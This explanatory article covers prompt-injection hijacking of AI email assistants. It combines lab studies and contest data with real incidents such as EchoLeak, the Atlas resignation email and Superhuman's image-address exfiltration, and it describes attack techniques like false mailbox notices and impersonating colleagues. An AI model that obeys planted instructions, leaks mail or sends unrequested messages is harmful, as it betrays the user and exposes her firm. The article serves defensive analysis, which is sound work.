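# Hijacked AI assistants that misuse an employee's credentials, and how unexpected outgoing email can reveal them

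## How an assistant comes to act with an employee's authority

An email assistant is a language model connected to a user's mailbox, and often to their calendar, shared files and other work tools. It can search old messages, summarise long threads, write replies and, if the user allows it, send them under the user's name. An assistant is hijacked when an outsider gains control of its actions. The outsider can then use the employee's own account to email colleagues, customers or a bank, who will see a message from someone they know. The user may notice nothing because the assistant works in the background, and the first visible sign can be an outgoing email that should not have been sent.

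In a hypothetical firm, 5,000 employees each send 40 messages a day, for a total of 200,000, some to colleagues and some to people outside the firm. One employee is an accounts clerk who handles invoices, payment reminders and suppliers' bank details. Her AI assistant can search her mailbox, draft messages and send them. A clerk like her is an obvious target because a plausible message from accounts can persuade someone to send money.

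### From a request to a tool call

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email assistant into the language model, the framework around it and the mail service. The model takes in text and produces more text, and has no access of its own to the mailbox. The framework is ordinary software that assembles the text the model reads, keeps track of the task and gives the model tools for actions such as searching, drafting, sending and deleting mail. The mail service, such as Gmail or Outlook, stores the messages and carries out these actions. A connector links the framework to the mail service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.

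Suppose the clerk asks her assistant to find last week's invoice from the paper supplier and tell them when the firm will pay. The framework combines her request with a description of each tool and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing description of the assistant's role and limits. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. In this case, it calls the search tool with the supplier's name and a range of dates. The framework passes the call to the mail service and adds the text of the matching messages to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer input and produces a call to the sending tool, with a recipient, a subject and a body, and the service sends the message. Only some products ask the clerk to approve the message before sending it.

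Wu and colleagues write the input at each step, in slightly simplified notation, as C = ⟨P, I, M, Ω⟩, where P is the system prompt, I the user's instruction, M the mailbox content retrieved so far and Ω the set of tools. M is empty at first and grows as the assistant searches. The next action depends on all four, and on what state the mailbox seems to be in, which the model infers from them. If a notice of failed delivery turns up among the search results, the model may conclude that a message needs sending again. It bases this on the retrieved text, without a separate report from the mail service. The same request from the clerk can therefore lead to different actions on different days, depending on which emails the search returns.

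Outsiders write much of what is in an employee's mailbox, since anyone who knows the address can send email to it. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content the assistant reads, so that it follows them instead of the user's. The system prompt guards against this by confining the assistant to its role, and training makes the model inclined to refuse openly harmful requests. Wu and colleagues found that these protections mostly work against blunt commands but mostly fail against text that looks like routine email business.

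### A token in place of a password

The mail service carries out the assistant's requests because the clerk, or her employer, once agreed to it. The usual mechanism is OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes it as a way for a third-party application to obtain limited access to a service on behalf of the owner, through an approval step. The clerk signs in with her mail provider, sees a list of the permissions the assistant is requesting, and consents. The provider then issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to each request, so the assistant never holds her password. This arrangement is called delegated access. Its weakness is that a token ordinarily works for anyone who presents it, even when the clerk is away from her desk.

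What the token can reach depends on its type. Microsoft explains in its overview of permissions for its cloud services that under delegated access, an application acts for a signed-in user and can do only what both its own permissions and the user's allow. An application can also have app-only access, which lets it act under its own identity with no user signed in, but only an administrator can consent to this. According to Microsoft's guidance on sending from another user's address, an application with an application token and an administrator's consent to send mail can send as any user in the organisation. In the example firm, an application token of this kind exposes 5,000 mailboxes, compared with one for a delegated token held by the clerk's assistant.

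Reading, drafting and sending email can in principle require separate permissions, but Gmail has no permission for drafting alone. In the list of Gmail permissions that Google publishes for developers, one lets an application view messages and settings, another lets it only send, and a third lets it manage drafts and send. An assistant that is only supposed to draft in Gmail therefore holds a token that also allows sending, and only the assistant's own software restricts it to drafting. Microsoft separates drafting from sending. Its permission *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite.Shared* lets an application create, read, update and delete mail but not send it, while *Mail.Send.Shared* lets an application send as the signed-in user and save a copy in her Sent Items folder, without general access to read or change the mailbox. A firm using Microsoft's service can therefore give a clerk an assistant whose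 drafts go out only when she sends them, whatever the model has read. That seems the better design for anyone in accounts, though it is less convenient.

### What can leave, and by which path

Permissions also set the limit of the damage. As Wu and colleagues put it for planted emails, the impact goes as far as the permissions granted to the assistant and no further. Sending is the most obvious of these permissions, but an assistant with several tools has other outgoing channels, meaning paths by which data or a message can leave:

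- A sent email. It can be a new message, a forwarded one or a reply inside an existing thread, where the recipient is expecting to hear from the clerk anyway.
- A draft that the clerk sends herself after a quick look. The assistant needs no permission to send for this.
- A forwarding rule or filter, which goes on copying new mail to an outside address long after the assistant has finished. Google keeps settings and filters under permissions separate from the one for sending.
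- A web request. When an assistant opens a web address, or the program that displays its answer loads a picture from one, data can travel inside the address. No email leaves at all.
- A shared file, through a public link or through access for an outside account.
- A calendar invitation, a chat message or an entry in some other system for which the assistant has a connector.
- The assistant's own answer to the clerk. Wu and colleagues count deceptive output among the harms of a hijack, next to harvesting private data and sending phishing mail. If a false summary persuades her to pay the wrong account, the money leaves by her own hand.

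The clerk's assistant can only search, draft and send, so it cannot set up a forwarding rule or share a file. A colleague in another department may well have an assistant that can do both, and a firm that watches only its outgoing email will not see either action.

### Why the message passes the sender checks

Receiving mail systems use three standards to check where a message came from. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving system checks the connecting server against that list. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature, with which the owner of the signing domain claims "some responsibility" for the message (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011). A valid signature shows that the signed content has not changed since it was signed.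 *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* distinguishes the signer's identity from that of the purported author. The third standard, DMARC, ties the SPF and DKIM results to the sender that the recipient sees. Under its current version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (edited by Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line, either exactly or as part of the same organisation's domain.

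Now let the clerk's hijacked assistant send a customer a message with new bank details. The request reaches the mail service with a valid token. The service sends the message from the same servers as the rest of the firm's mail, so SPF passes. It signs the message with the firm's key, as it signs everything, so DKIM passes too. The From line shows the firm's own domain, which matches, and the message passes DMARC. (All this assumes that the firm has set up its records properly. If it has not, its honest mail has the same trouble.)

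The checks have all worked correctly here. Herr and Levine state that the mechanisms validate only the use of a domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign, and that a pass implies no judgement about the value of the message. Content analysis is outside the scope of the standard. DMARC exists to stop strangers from forging a firm's exact domain, and a hijacked assistant does not forge anything. Even a stricter check that verified the full address would correctly identify the clerk's own mailbox, but the message contains no record of her intention for a server to inspect.

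An SPF pass can even help the attacker. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)*, notes that receivers can combine a pass with a list of known good domains to skip some or all of their other checks before delivery. A long-standing customer may well have put the firm on such a list. Kitterman also describes SPF as a check between the border servers of different organisations, which internal servers do not repeat, so an email from the clerk's assistant to the firm's own head of finance may not get an SPF check at all.

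### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program in the assistant's position has long been called a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about the use of language features in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

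Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its licence for SYSX and the rights of the user who had started it. It "serves two masters", he wrote, and could not specify which authority it meant to use for each file. The code had been correct until the licence was added. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to write to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy's colleagues added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and authorises a program to write to it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have made it write to the billing file without a capability for that file too.

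The email assistant fits this pattern closely. The outsider cannot open the clerk's mailbox, but he can pass input to a program that can. Like Tymshare's operating system, the mail service checks the authority of the program making the request, finds it sufficient, and carries out the request.

The assistant is a harder case than Hardy's compiler, however. Hardy's user had started the compiler and brought some authority of their own, while the outsider who writes to the clerk is not a user of her assistant and contributes only text. Switching between authorities would therefore achieve little, since the wanted and unwanted messages are both sent with the clerk's token. The compiler also received a file name in a place meant for file names, and its code determined what happened next, so a patient programmer could have examined every situation in which it wrote a file. This is impossible for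 an assistant, because any sentence in any message it reads may affect its next tool call, depending on the wording, the model and the rest of the input.

Capabilities could still limit where the assistant sends email. When the task is to answer the paper supplier, the framework could give the assistant a capability that lets it write only to that supplier, which would keep the clerk's invoices from going to a stranger. The reply to the supplier could still contain a false sentence, however, and this approach works poorly for requests such as "write to everyone mentioned in this thread", where the recipients come from text that outsiders may have written.

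### Three routes, and the plain mistake

Planted content requires the least of an attacker. In the threat model of Wu and colleagues, the attacker knows the victim's email address and can send mail to it, but has not compromised her device, her password, the mail server or the assistant's software. In their formula, the attacker can write only to M. The attacker sends one message, which the victim may never open. Her assistant retrieves it during an unrelated task, then makes tool calls with its own valid token and sends a set of invoices to an address she has never written to.

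An attacker can also target the software or the access token. An altered connector may add a recipient to every outgoing message, even when the clerk's request is genuine and the model's tool call is correct. An attacker who copies the token can call the mail service directly, bypassing the model along with its system prompt and safety training. Even good defences against prompt injection don't prevent either attack.

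An intruder can also get into the clerk's account, with a stolen password for example, and type requests into her assistant. His requests go into I, the place reserved for the user. A search of her inbox for planted text will find none, and the model has no conflict between user and outsider to resolve, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two. He can use the assistant to learn which suppliers the firm pays and who approves the payments, without reading through years of correspondence himself. Of the three routes, only planted content makes the assistant a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. An altered connector corrupts the deputy, while an intruder with account access impersonates the user to a deputy that is working properly.

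An assistant can also send a confidential document to the wrong person without any attack. For example, the clerk asks her assistant to send an account statement to Anna, her mailbox contains two Annas, and the assistant sends it to the one who works for a competitor. A planted email, an altered connector or an intruder could have produced the identical message from the same genuine account. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to know what the clerk asked for, what the assistant had read, which tool calls followed and which machine presented the token. The firm's next step depends on the cause. It owes somebody an apology after a mix-up of names, it has to revoke a stolen token, and if the cause was a planted email, it should look for the same email in the other 4,999 mailboxes.

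## Laboratory experiments on planted emails

In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Kai Greshake and colleagues described how a model can be hijacked through the material it reads, an attack they called indirect prompt injection. In 2024 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, a simulated environment where researchers can compare how models handle identical office tasks when some of the content they read contains an attack. Its attacks followed fixed templates, however, and newer models came to resist them almost completely. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues cite success rates of at most 0.2% against GPT-5 on benchmarks of this kind, but when they tested GPT-5 on attacks that people had written for a contest, 22.8% worked.

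### A contest with 839 attackers

The contest ran in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct texts. Each submission was the subject and body of an email, which the organisers placed in a mailbox of invented messages. A simulated user then gave an assistant a routine request. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a prescribed text to a prescribed address in an email the user had not asked for.

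The routine request varied across four settings. In one, the user wanted a summary of the two latest emails, one of which was the attack. In another, there were ten emails, with the attack in the middle. In the other two, the assistant had to search the mailbox for a project or a budget, so the attack first had to rank among the ten most relevant results. In the budget setting, the assistant also had to steal a profit forecast by finding it in a different email and copying the figure into its outgoing message.

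Each level of the contest paired one of these settings with a model and a defence. The models were Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, both now old. The first defence, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The second was Prompt Shield, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft. The third used another language model to judge whether an email contained an injection. The fourth, TaskTracker, checked the model's internal state for signs that its task had shifted after it read the email. The hardest levels combined all four defences.

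Participants knew which defence they faced and, in general terms, how it worked. After each submission they learned how far the email had got, and there was no penalty for failure. An attacker emailing a real accounts clerk gets no such feedback, and each failed email may stay in the clerk's mailbox as evidence.

In the first round, the assistant retrieved 362,000 of about 371,000 submissions. The table shows what happened next to the retrieved emails, in rounded numbers.

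| Stage reached | Not flagged by a defence | Flagged as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Correct address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Correct address and text | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of all submissions got through every stage. The search filtered out few of them, partly because two of the settings always included the attack. Of the unflagged emails, 96% failed because the model made no call to send an email. Another 4,200 produced a call with the wrong address or text.

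About 19% of the flagged emails led the model to make a tool call to send an email, compared with 4% of the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between escaping detection and achieving the goal. The defences still flagged 88% of the emails that produced the complete action (21,400 of 24,400).

The rate per submission partly reflects how teams worked, because a team could send hundreds of drafts to one difficult level. The organisers therefore also counted the share of teams that solved a level after trying it. In the budget setting with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams got past the text classifier, 32% past the judge and 17% past all the defences together. In the second round, no team got past all the defences together on GPT-4o-mini. That round had no settings with a search, and the organisers had changed several defences at once, so the result does not show which change helped.

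GPT-4o-mini was hardest to hijack when it had only two emails to read, although the organisers had meant this setting to be easy for attackers. Many successful attacks read like ordinary work email, which may explain why two versions of the text classifier detected only 60% and 68% of them in a later replay of first-round attacks that had triggered the sending tool. The judge detected 99.4% in the same replay.

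Newer models resisted more of the collected attacks, but many still succeeded. The success rate was 58% against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 32% against Meta SecAlign, which its developers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. On older benchmarks, the success rate against SecAlign had stayed below 5%. Abdelnabi and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on patterns in the successful ones. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. The researchers did not try to improve the attacks that failed, so the 2% success rate against GPT-5.2 is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

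### False notices about the mailbox

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as well, and their planted emails succeeded in 72.5% of trials. The messages imitated notices about the state of the mailbox. A language model wrote five messages for each combination of the six models and four aims. The researchers ran each message in four common frameworks, for a total of 480 trials. They judged success by visible effects. Data theft counted only if the private email arrived in the attacker's inbox, and phishing counted only if a contact received the test link from the victim's address.

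The planted emails succeeded in 353 trials, or 73.54%. They succeeded most often at getting the assistant to give the user a false answer (79.17%), which involves no sending, followed by data theft (76.67%), filling the mailbox with drafts or deleting messages (70.83%), and sending phishing mail (67.5%).

| Model | Success over all four aims | Phishing mail sent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | 16 of 20 |
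| GLM-4.6 | 82.5% | 16 of 20 |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.75% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 13 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 12 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5% | 10 of 20 |

The phishing results for each model are rough because they come from only 20 trials. A result of 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 70%. Wu and colleagues give a range of 69% to 77% for the overall rate, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because their range treats all 480 trials as independent, even though the trials reuse 120 messages. The uncertainty is still far too small to account for the difference from the simple template attacks, which succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials.

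TAP, an automated search for effective wording, was the strongest competing method, with a success rate of 33.13%. Wu and colleagues had tuned it on an older model and kept the result fixed, so a newer search might do better. When they removed only the false notice from their own messages, the success rate fell to 23.13%. The notice is also a weakness because software can check its claim against the mail server. When they added such a check, none of the 480 attacks succeeded. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers each flagged only 6 to 11 of the 120 messages.

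The 127 failed attempts show how much of the models' resistance was deliberate. In 48 of them, the model doubted or ignored the notice, or accepted it without taking the proposed action. It refused outright in 16, and in 12 the attack stopped at a request for confirmation or further authorisation. That leaves 51 failures, 40% of the total, with more mundane causes:

- In 25, the assistant completed only part of the task, chose the wrong tool or filled in its fields incorrectly.
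- In 14, its behaviour did not match the researchers' definition of success.
- In 12, a tool or permission was missing, or the software crashed.

These failures are not very reassuring, because a more capable assistant makes fewer such mistakes. If all 51 attempts had gone through, the success rate would have been 84%.

### What "all 63 applications" means

Wu and colleagues also attacked 63 existing email applications, and eventually hijacked every one. They found 104 candidates on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models, and kept those that they could connect to a test mailbox and that completed the planned task. This selection favours open software that a researcher can install, so the sample does not represent the assistants that large firms buy for their staff. Still, it is not a collection of abandoned demonstrations, since fifty of the applications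 had both an official public page and a history of numbered releases. Their median number of GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, was 5,323, though stars measure attention, not the number of users.

In these tests, the researchers attempted only data theft, using invented private emails, and counted the attempts until an attack on each application first succeeded. The 378 combinations with Gmail and the six models took 696 attempts, an average of 1.84 each. The 492 combinations with GPT-5.2 and ten mail services took 931, an average of 1.89. Wu and colleagues add these to get 870 tests, but the 63 combinations of Gmail and GPT-5.2 appear in both groups, with the same 121 attempts, so only 807 seem to be distinct.

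The researchers state no limit on the number of attempts, and without one, any application with some chance of failing will eventually fail. The success rate per email is more informative. Attackers succeeded in 378 of 696 attempts, or about 54%, compared with 76.67% for data theft in the controlled trials. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures are 42% and 60%. The real applications were therefore somewhat harder to hijack than the researchers' own test assistants, even though the eventual success rate of 100% is higher than 73.54%.

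The researchers also controlled both mailboxes and could make the assistant process each message. An outsider has to wait until the clerk makes a request that leads the assistant to the outsider's email. It also matters whether the assistant can act without approval. Of the 63 applications, 57 ran fully automatically and six required the user to confirm sensitive actions. Wu and colleagues also count these six as hijacked, but do not explain how a private email left an application that should have held it for approval.

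The tested models are no longer the newest. OpenAI has released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra since GPT-5.2, and Anthropic has released Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 since Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wu and colleagues ran every application with six different models, which suggests that the owner of such an application can often switch to a better one. The results apply to installations that nobody has updated, which many firms will have.

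### Mail that seems to come from a colleague

The attacker in these trials was an outsider with his own account. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied planted emails that used the name of someone the user works with. They tested OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, on 120 invented cases from fields such as finance, law and healthcare. In 40 of these cases, the attack was an email among 14 to 20 legitimate ones. The assistant reached it after 45 turns of normal work with the user.

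The email attacks succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-5.1, 67.5% with DeepSeek V3, 60% with Kimi K2.5, 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who required stolen mail to arrive, whereas Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if, for example, the harmful content ended up in an email draft. The success rate of email attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 45% to 62.5% when Wei and colleagues replaced the OpenClaw framework with Nanobot.

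Requests for data worked best when they seemed to come from the team lead or the user's direct manager, but seniority did not always make a sender more persuasive. A request from the treasurer, who worked alongside the user, succeeded, while one from the chief financial officer failed. Wei and colleagues conclude that the assistants judged whether the sender would plausibly make that request. The assistants treated automated senders as suspicious and rejected unknown addresses outright. The researchers do not report success rates by rank, so the size of the effect is unclear.

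Wei and colleagues measured the effect of names in eight cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with five marked secrets. When the files named the user's colleagues and the attack email was sent under one of those names, all 40 secrets appeared in the assistant's output. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles, 19 appeared. They call the model's behavior identity verification, but that term seems too strong. The model had only matched a name in an email to a name in a file, and anyone who knows the staff list can supply a matching name.

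The rejection of unknown addresses is hard to reconcile with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose outside emails hijacked the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 in more than half of trials. The results probably differ because the messages claimed to be different things. The credibility of a colleague's request depends on the sender, but a notice about the mailbox looks automated, so the model may give little weight to who sent it.

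Once one account at the clerk's firm is compromised, an email from a real colleague is a realistic threat. If someone hijacks the assistant in her manager's mailbox, its emails reach the clerk's assistant under a name that appears throughout her files. The Morris II worm, an experimental attack, spreads this way, copying itself from one assistant to the next.

Assistants often caught false information by comparing it with other records. In an early version of one case, an email that appeared to come from the treasurer asked for a change to some stored values. The assistant checked five files, found that they agreed with each other but not with the email, and warned of business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a business contact, often to divert a payment. The researchers then put the false values into a file of their own, but the assistant rejected that file because it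 disagreed with the others. The assistant accepted a fraudulent bank routing number only after the researchers had placed it in five separate sources, including meeting notes and an audit record.

An outsider who can only send email cannot do that. Wei and colleagues elsewhere describe an attacker who controls a single channel, and that attacker could not do it either, so some of their successful email attacks assume an attacker with more access. The comparison is only as reliable as the records the clerk's assistant can search. Checking the supplier's bank details in an accounting system that outsiders cannot edit is more reliable than searching old correspondence, much of which outsiders wrote.

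Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a password or carried out a destructive action in these tests, whichever channel the attack used. It did disclose data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so, often in a document or draft that the user had requested. An outgoing email that leaks data this way is hard to spot because the user expects it and the recipient may be the right one. In a sample of eight finance cases, lengthening the conversation from ten turns to 64 raised the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 50% to 77.5%.

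### Rates in recent system cards

The lowest published attack success rates come from the models' developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for planted instructions from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes the model and its safety tests. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model not made by Anthropic.

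According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes, after its models had scored almost perfectly on the previous test. The results are not specific to email. Anthropic also published the scores, which compare its own models with those of competitors, so the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is probably more reliable than the ranking of competitors.

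The success rate also depends on the attacker. VentureBeat reports that a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the model succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% when the model had extra safeguards around it. Both figures are well above the 0.5% for the same model on the fixed set of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

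In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, usually by its own user, so this claim does not show how often planted emails succeed.

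The 73% and 0.2% figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much the problem has shrunk. Wu and colleagues did not test Opus 5, and the 28 scenarios don't reproduce a mailbox full of false notices. Success rates can also vary greatly with the attack. Against GPT-5.2, one set of messages succeeded 2% of the time and another 72.5%. Opus 5 is very likely a safer choice for an email assistant than the models in the older experiments, but measuring how much safer would require a test with emails written to defeat it.

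### Ten emails instead of one

An attacker can send more than one email. Suppose each has a probability p of hijacking the assistant, and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the next. The probability that all of n emails fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each planted email independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 0.5% per email, it is about 5%. Even a low success rate per email can therefore add up to a worrying risk for a mailbox that strangers can write to every day.

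Real attempts are rarely independent, and published results can be used to check this. The table compares the reported result for several attempts with the result predicted from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards, come from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so only figures within the same row can be compared.

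| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, and by a wide margin at 100 attempts, probably because an average rate combines easy targets with hard ones. For example, if one assistant in ten falls for half of all planted emails and the other nine never fall for any, the average is 5% per email. The formula then predicts that about 40% of the assistants will have fallen for at least one after ten emails. The actual figure is about 10%, and further emails would barely raise it because the remaining assistants never fall for them.

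The contest results support the same conclusion. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed 89 submissions on average before their first success, with a spread of 426. If every submission had the same chance of success, the spread would be about as large as the average. Some teams evidently succeeded almost at once, while others needed thousands of attempts.

Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure improves his chances, and contest participants received feedback to help them do this. Defenders can learn too, and a firm may block everything else from the same source after one suspicious email.

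Suppose an attacker sends the same email to all 5,000 employees of the example firm, every assistant reads it, and each has a 0.5% chance of being hijacked. The expected number of hijacked assistants is 25, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the actual number will probably be close to that. But the firm's assistants probably share one model, one framework and one system prompt, so a message that works in one mailbox is likely to work in many others. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5% chance that all 5,000 assistants start sending the attacker's mail, and otherwise none do.

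## Tests against products in use

Wu and colleagues tested mostly open software. Other researchers have attacked commercial assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the email clients Shortwave and Superhuman, with the vendors' own defences in place. These tests produced far less numerical data than the laboratory experiments, but they show what an ordinary user had to do for an attack to succeed and how the stolen data or false message got out.

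### A resignation in place of an out-of-office reply

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent mode in which the model looks at web pages and clicks and types as the user would. If the user has signed in to her webmail, the agent can read and send email through the webmail page, without a connector to the mail service.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack in which an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. Captions in Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* show that the agent opened the latest unread email. It treated the instructions as authoritative, sent the resignation letter, and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

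OpenAI itself found the attack, using a language model it had trained to play the attacker. It trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and those that succeed are strengthened. The attacking model drafts a planted text and submits it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises and resubmits the text several times before it produces a final version. Unlike the human contestants in the laboratory experiments, OpenAI's attacker could read the agent's reasoning, which the company does not disclose to outsiders.

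OpenAI reports that this attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies missing from both outside reports and the company's own tests with human attackers. The company then trained a new version of the browser agent against the strongest attacks, so that it would ignore planted instructions and keep to the user's request. OpenAI gave the new model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. When the company repeated the demonstration, the agent recognised the prompt injection. But one success against a known attack is weak evidence that the agent will resist new ones, and OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update. The company doubts that anyone will ever solve prompt injection completely.

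OpenAI advises users to give the agent specific tasks, because a broad request to deal with the inbox leaves more room for planted instructions. The advice is sensible, but drafting an out-of-office reply is already a specific task. OpenAI also says it designed its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it doesn't explain how the resignation email got past that step. When Zenity Labs tried the browser, the agent only sometimes asked before opening a link.

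A firm that monitors outgoing mail would at least have had the resignation letter to examine. However, the letter came from the employee's real account, went to a colleague, and needed no attachment, link or bank details. The subject would be unusual for her, but most genuine resignations are also the first that person has sent to that chief executive. The clearest sign of a hijack was that she had asked the assistant for something else, and the mail server doesn't record those requests.

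### Data in the address of a picture

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 about a weakness it called EchoLeak, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of an attack on Copilot. The attacker sent one long email from outside the firm. It covered many subjects that employees tend to ask about, so that Copilot would retrieve it when answering ordinary questions. When the user asked such a question, Copilot wrote the most sensitive information it had at hand into the web address of a picture in its answer. The user's browser then tried to load the picture, which sent the information to the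 attacker's server.

Microsoft had several defences along this path. Its filter for planted instructions missed the email because the wording seemed to address a human reader. The browser loaded pictures only from approved sites, but one of the approved Microsoft services could pass a request on to an outside server. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but it followed an instruction in the planted text to leave this email out. The clerk in the example firm would have seen an answer to her question with no mention of the email that had shaped it.

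Researchers call such an attack zero-click because the user does not have to open the email or click on anything. The user still has to ask the assistant a question that leads it to the email, but this hardly limits an attack on someone who uses the assistant all day. Ravia knew of no setting or habit that would have prevented the attack.

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened: text from outside the firm made the model draw on data from inside it without the user's consent. A defence could look for this combination instead of suspicious wording, which would help against emails that read like ordinary business. But much of a clerk's ordinary work has the same form. For example, a supplier emails to ask when the firm will pay, and the answer is in the firm's own records. A strict rule against mixing the two would block the work the clerk uses the assistant for, so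 the defence also has to take into account what the clerk asked for and where the answer is going.

*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes how the assistant in the email client Superhuman leaked a user's mail. The user asked for a summary of recent mail, and the assistant retrieved everything from the past hour, including an unopened email with planted instructions. Following those instructions, it copied other messages into a web address and presented the address as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the messages to a Google form, on a site Superhuman had approved, and the attacker could read them in the form's responses. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

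To leak data, each assistant needed only access to the mailbox and a program that displayed images in its answers. Neither needed permission to send email, so letting the software draft but not send, as recommended earlier for accounts staff, would not have prevented either leak. A vendor can block this route by not displaying the images. Heinzelmann and Port, in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, found that Google and the email client Shortwave had both done so.

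### Web pages and lasting memory

Shortwave, which adds an assistant to a Gmail account, could leak private messages through web addresses. Heinzelmann and Port, of the security firm ERNW, reported the problem to the company in July 2025 and published their findings in September. Their planted email only had to be somewhere in the inbox. When the user clicked a ready-made button for organising the inbox or finding urgent messages, the assistant read the planted email along with the rest. The assistant could then search for a particular private message and put its text into a web address. In one version of the attack, the address appeared as a link to a special offer, and clicking it sent the data out. In another, the assistant opened the address itself with a tool for reading web pages.

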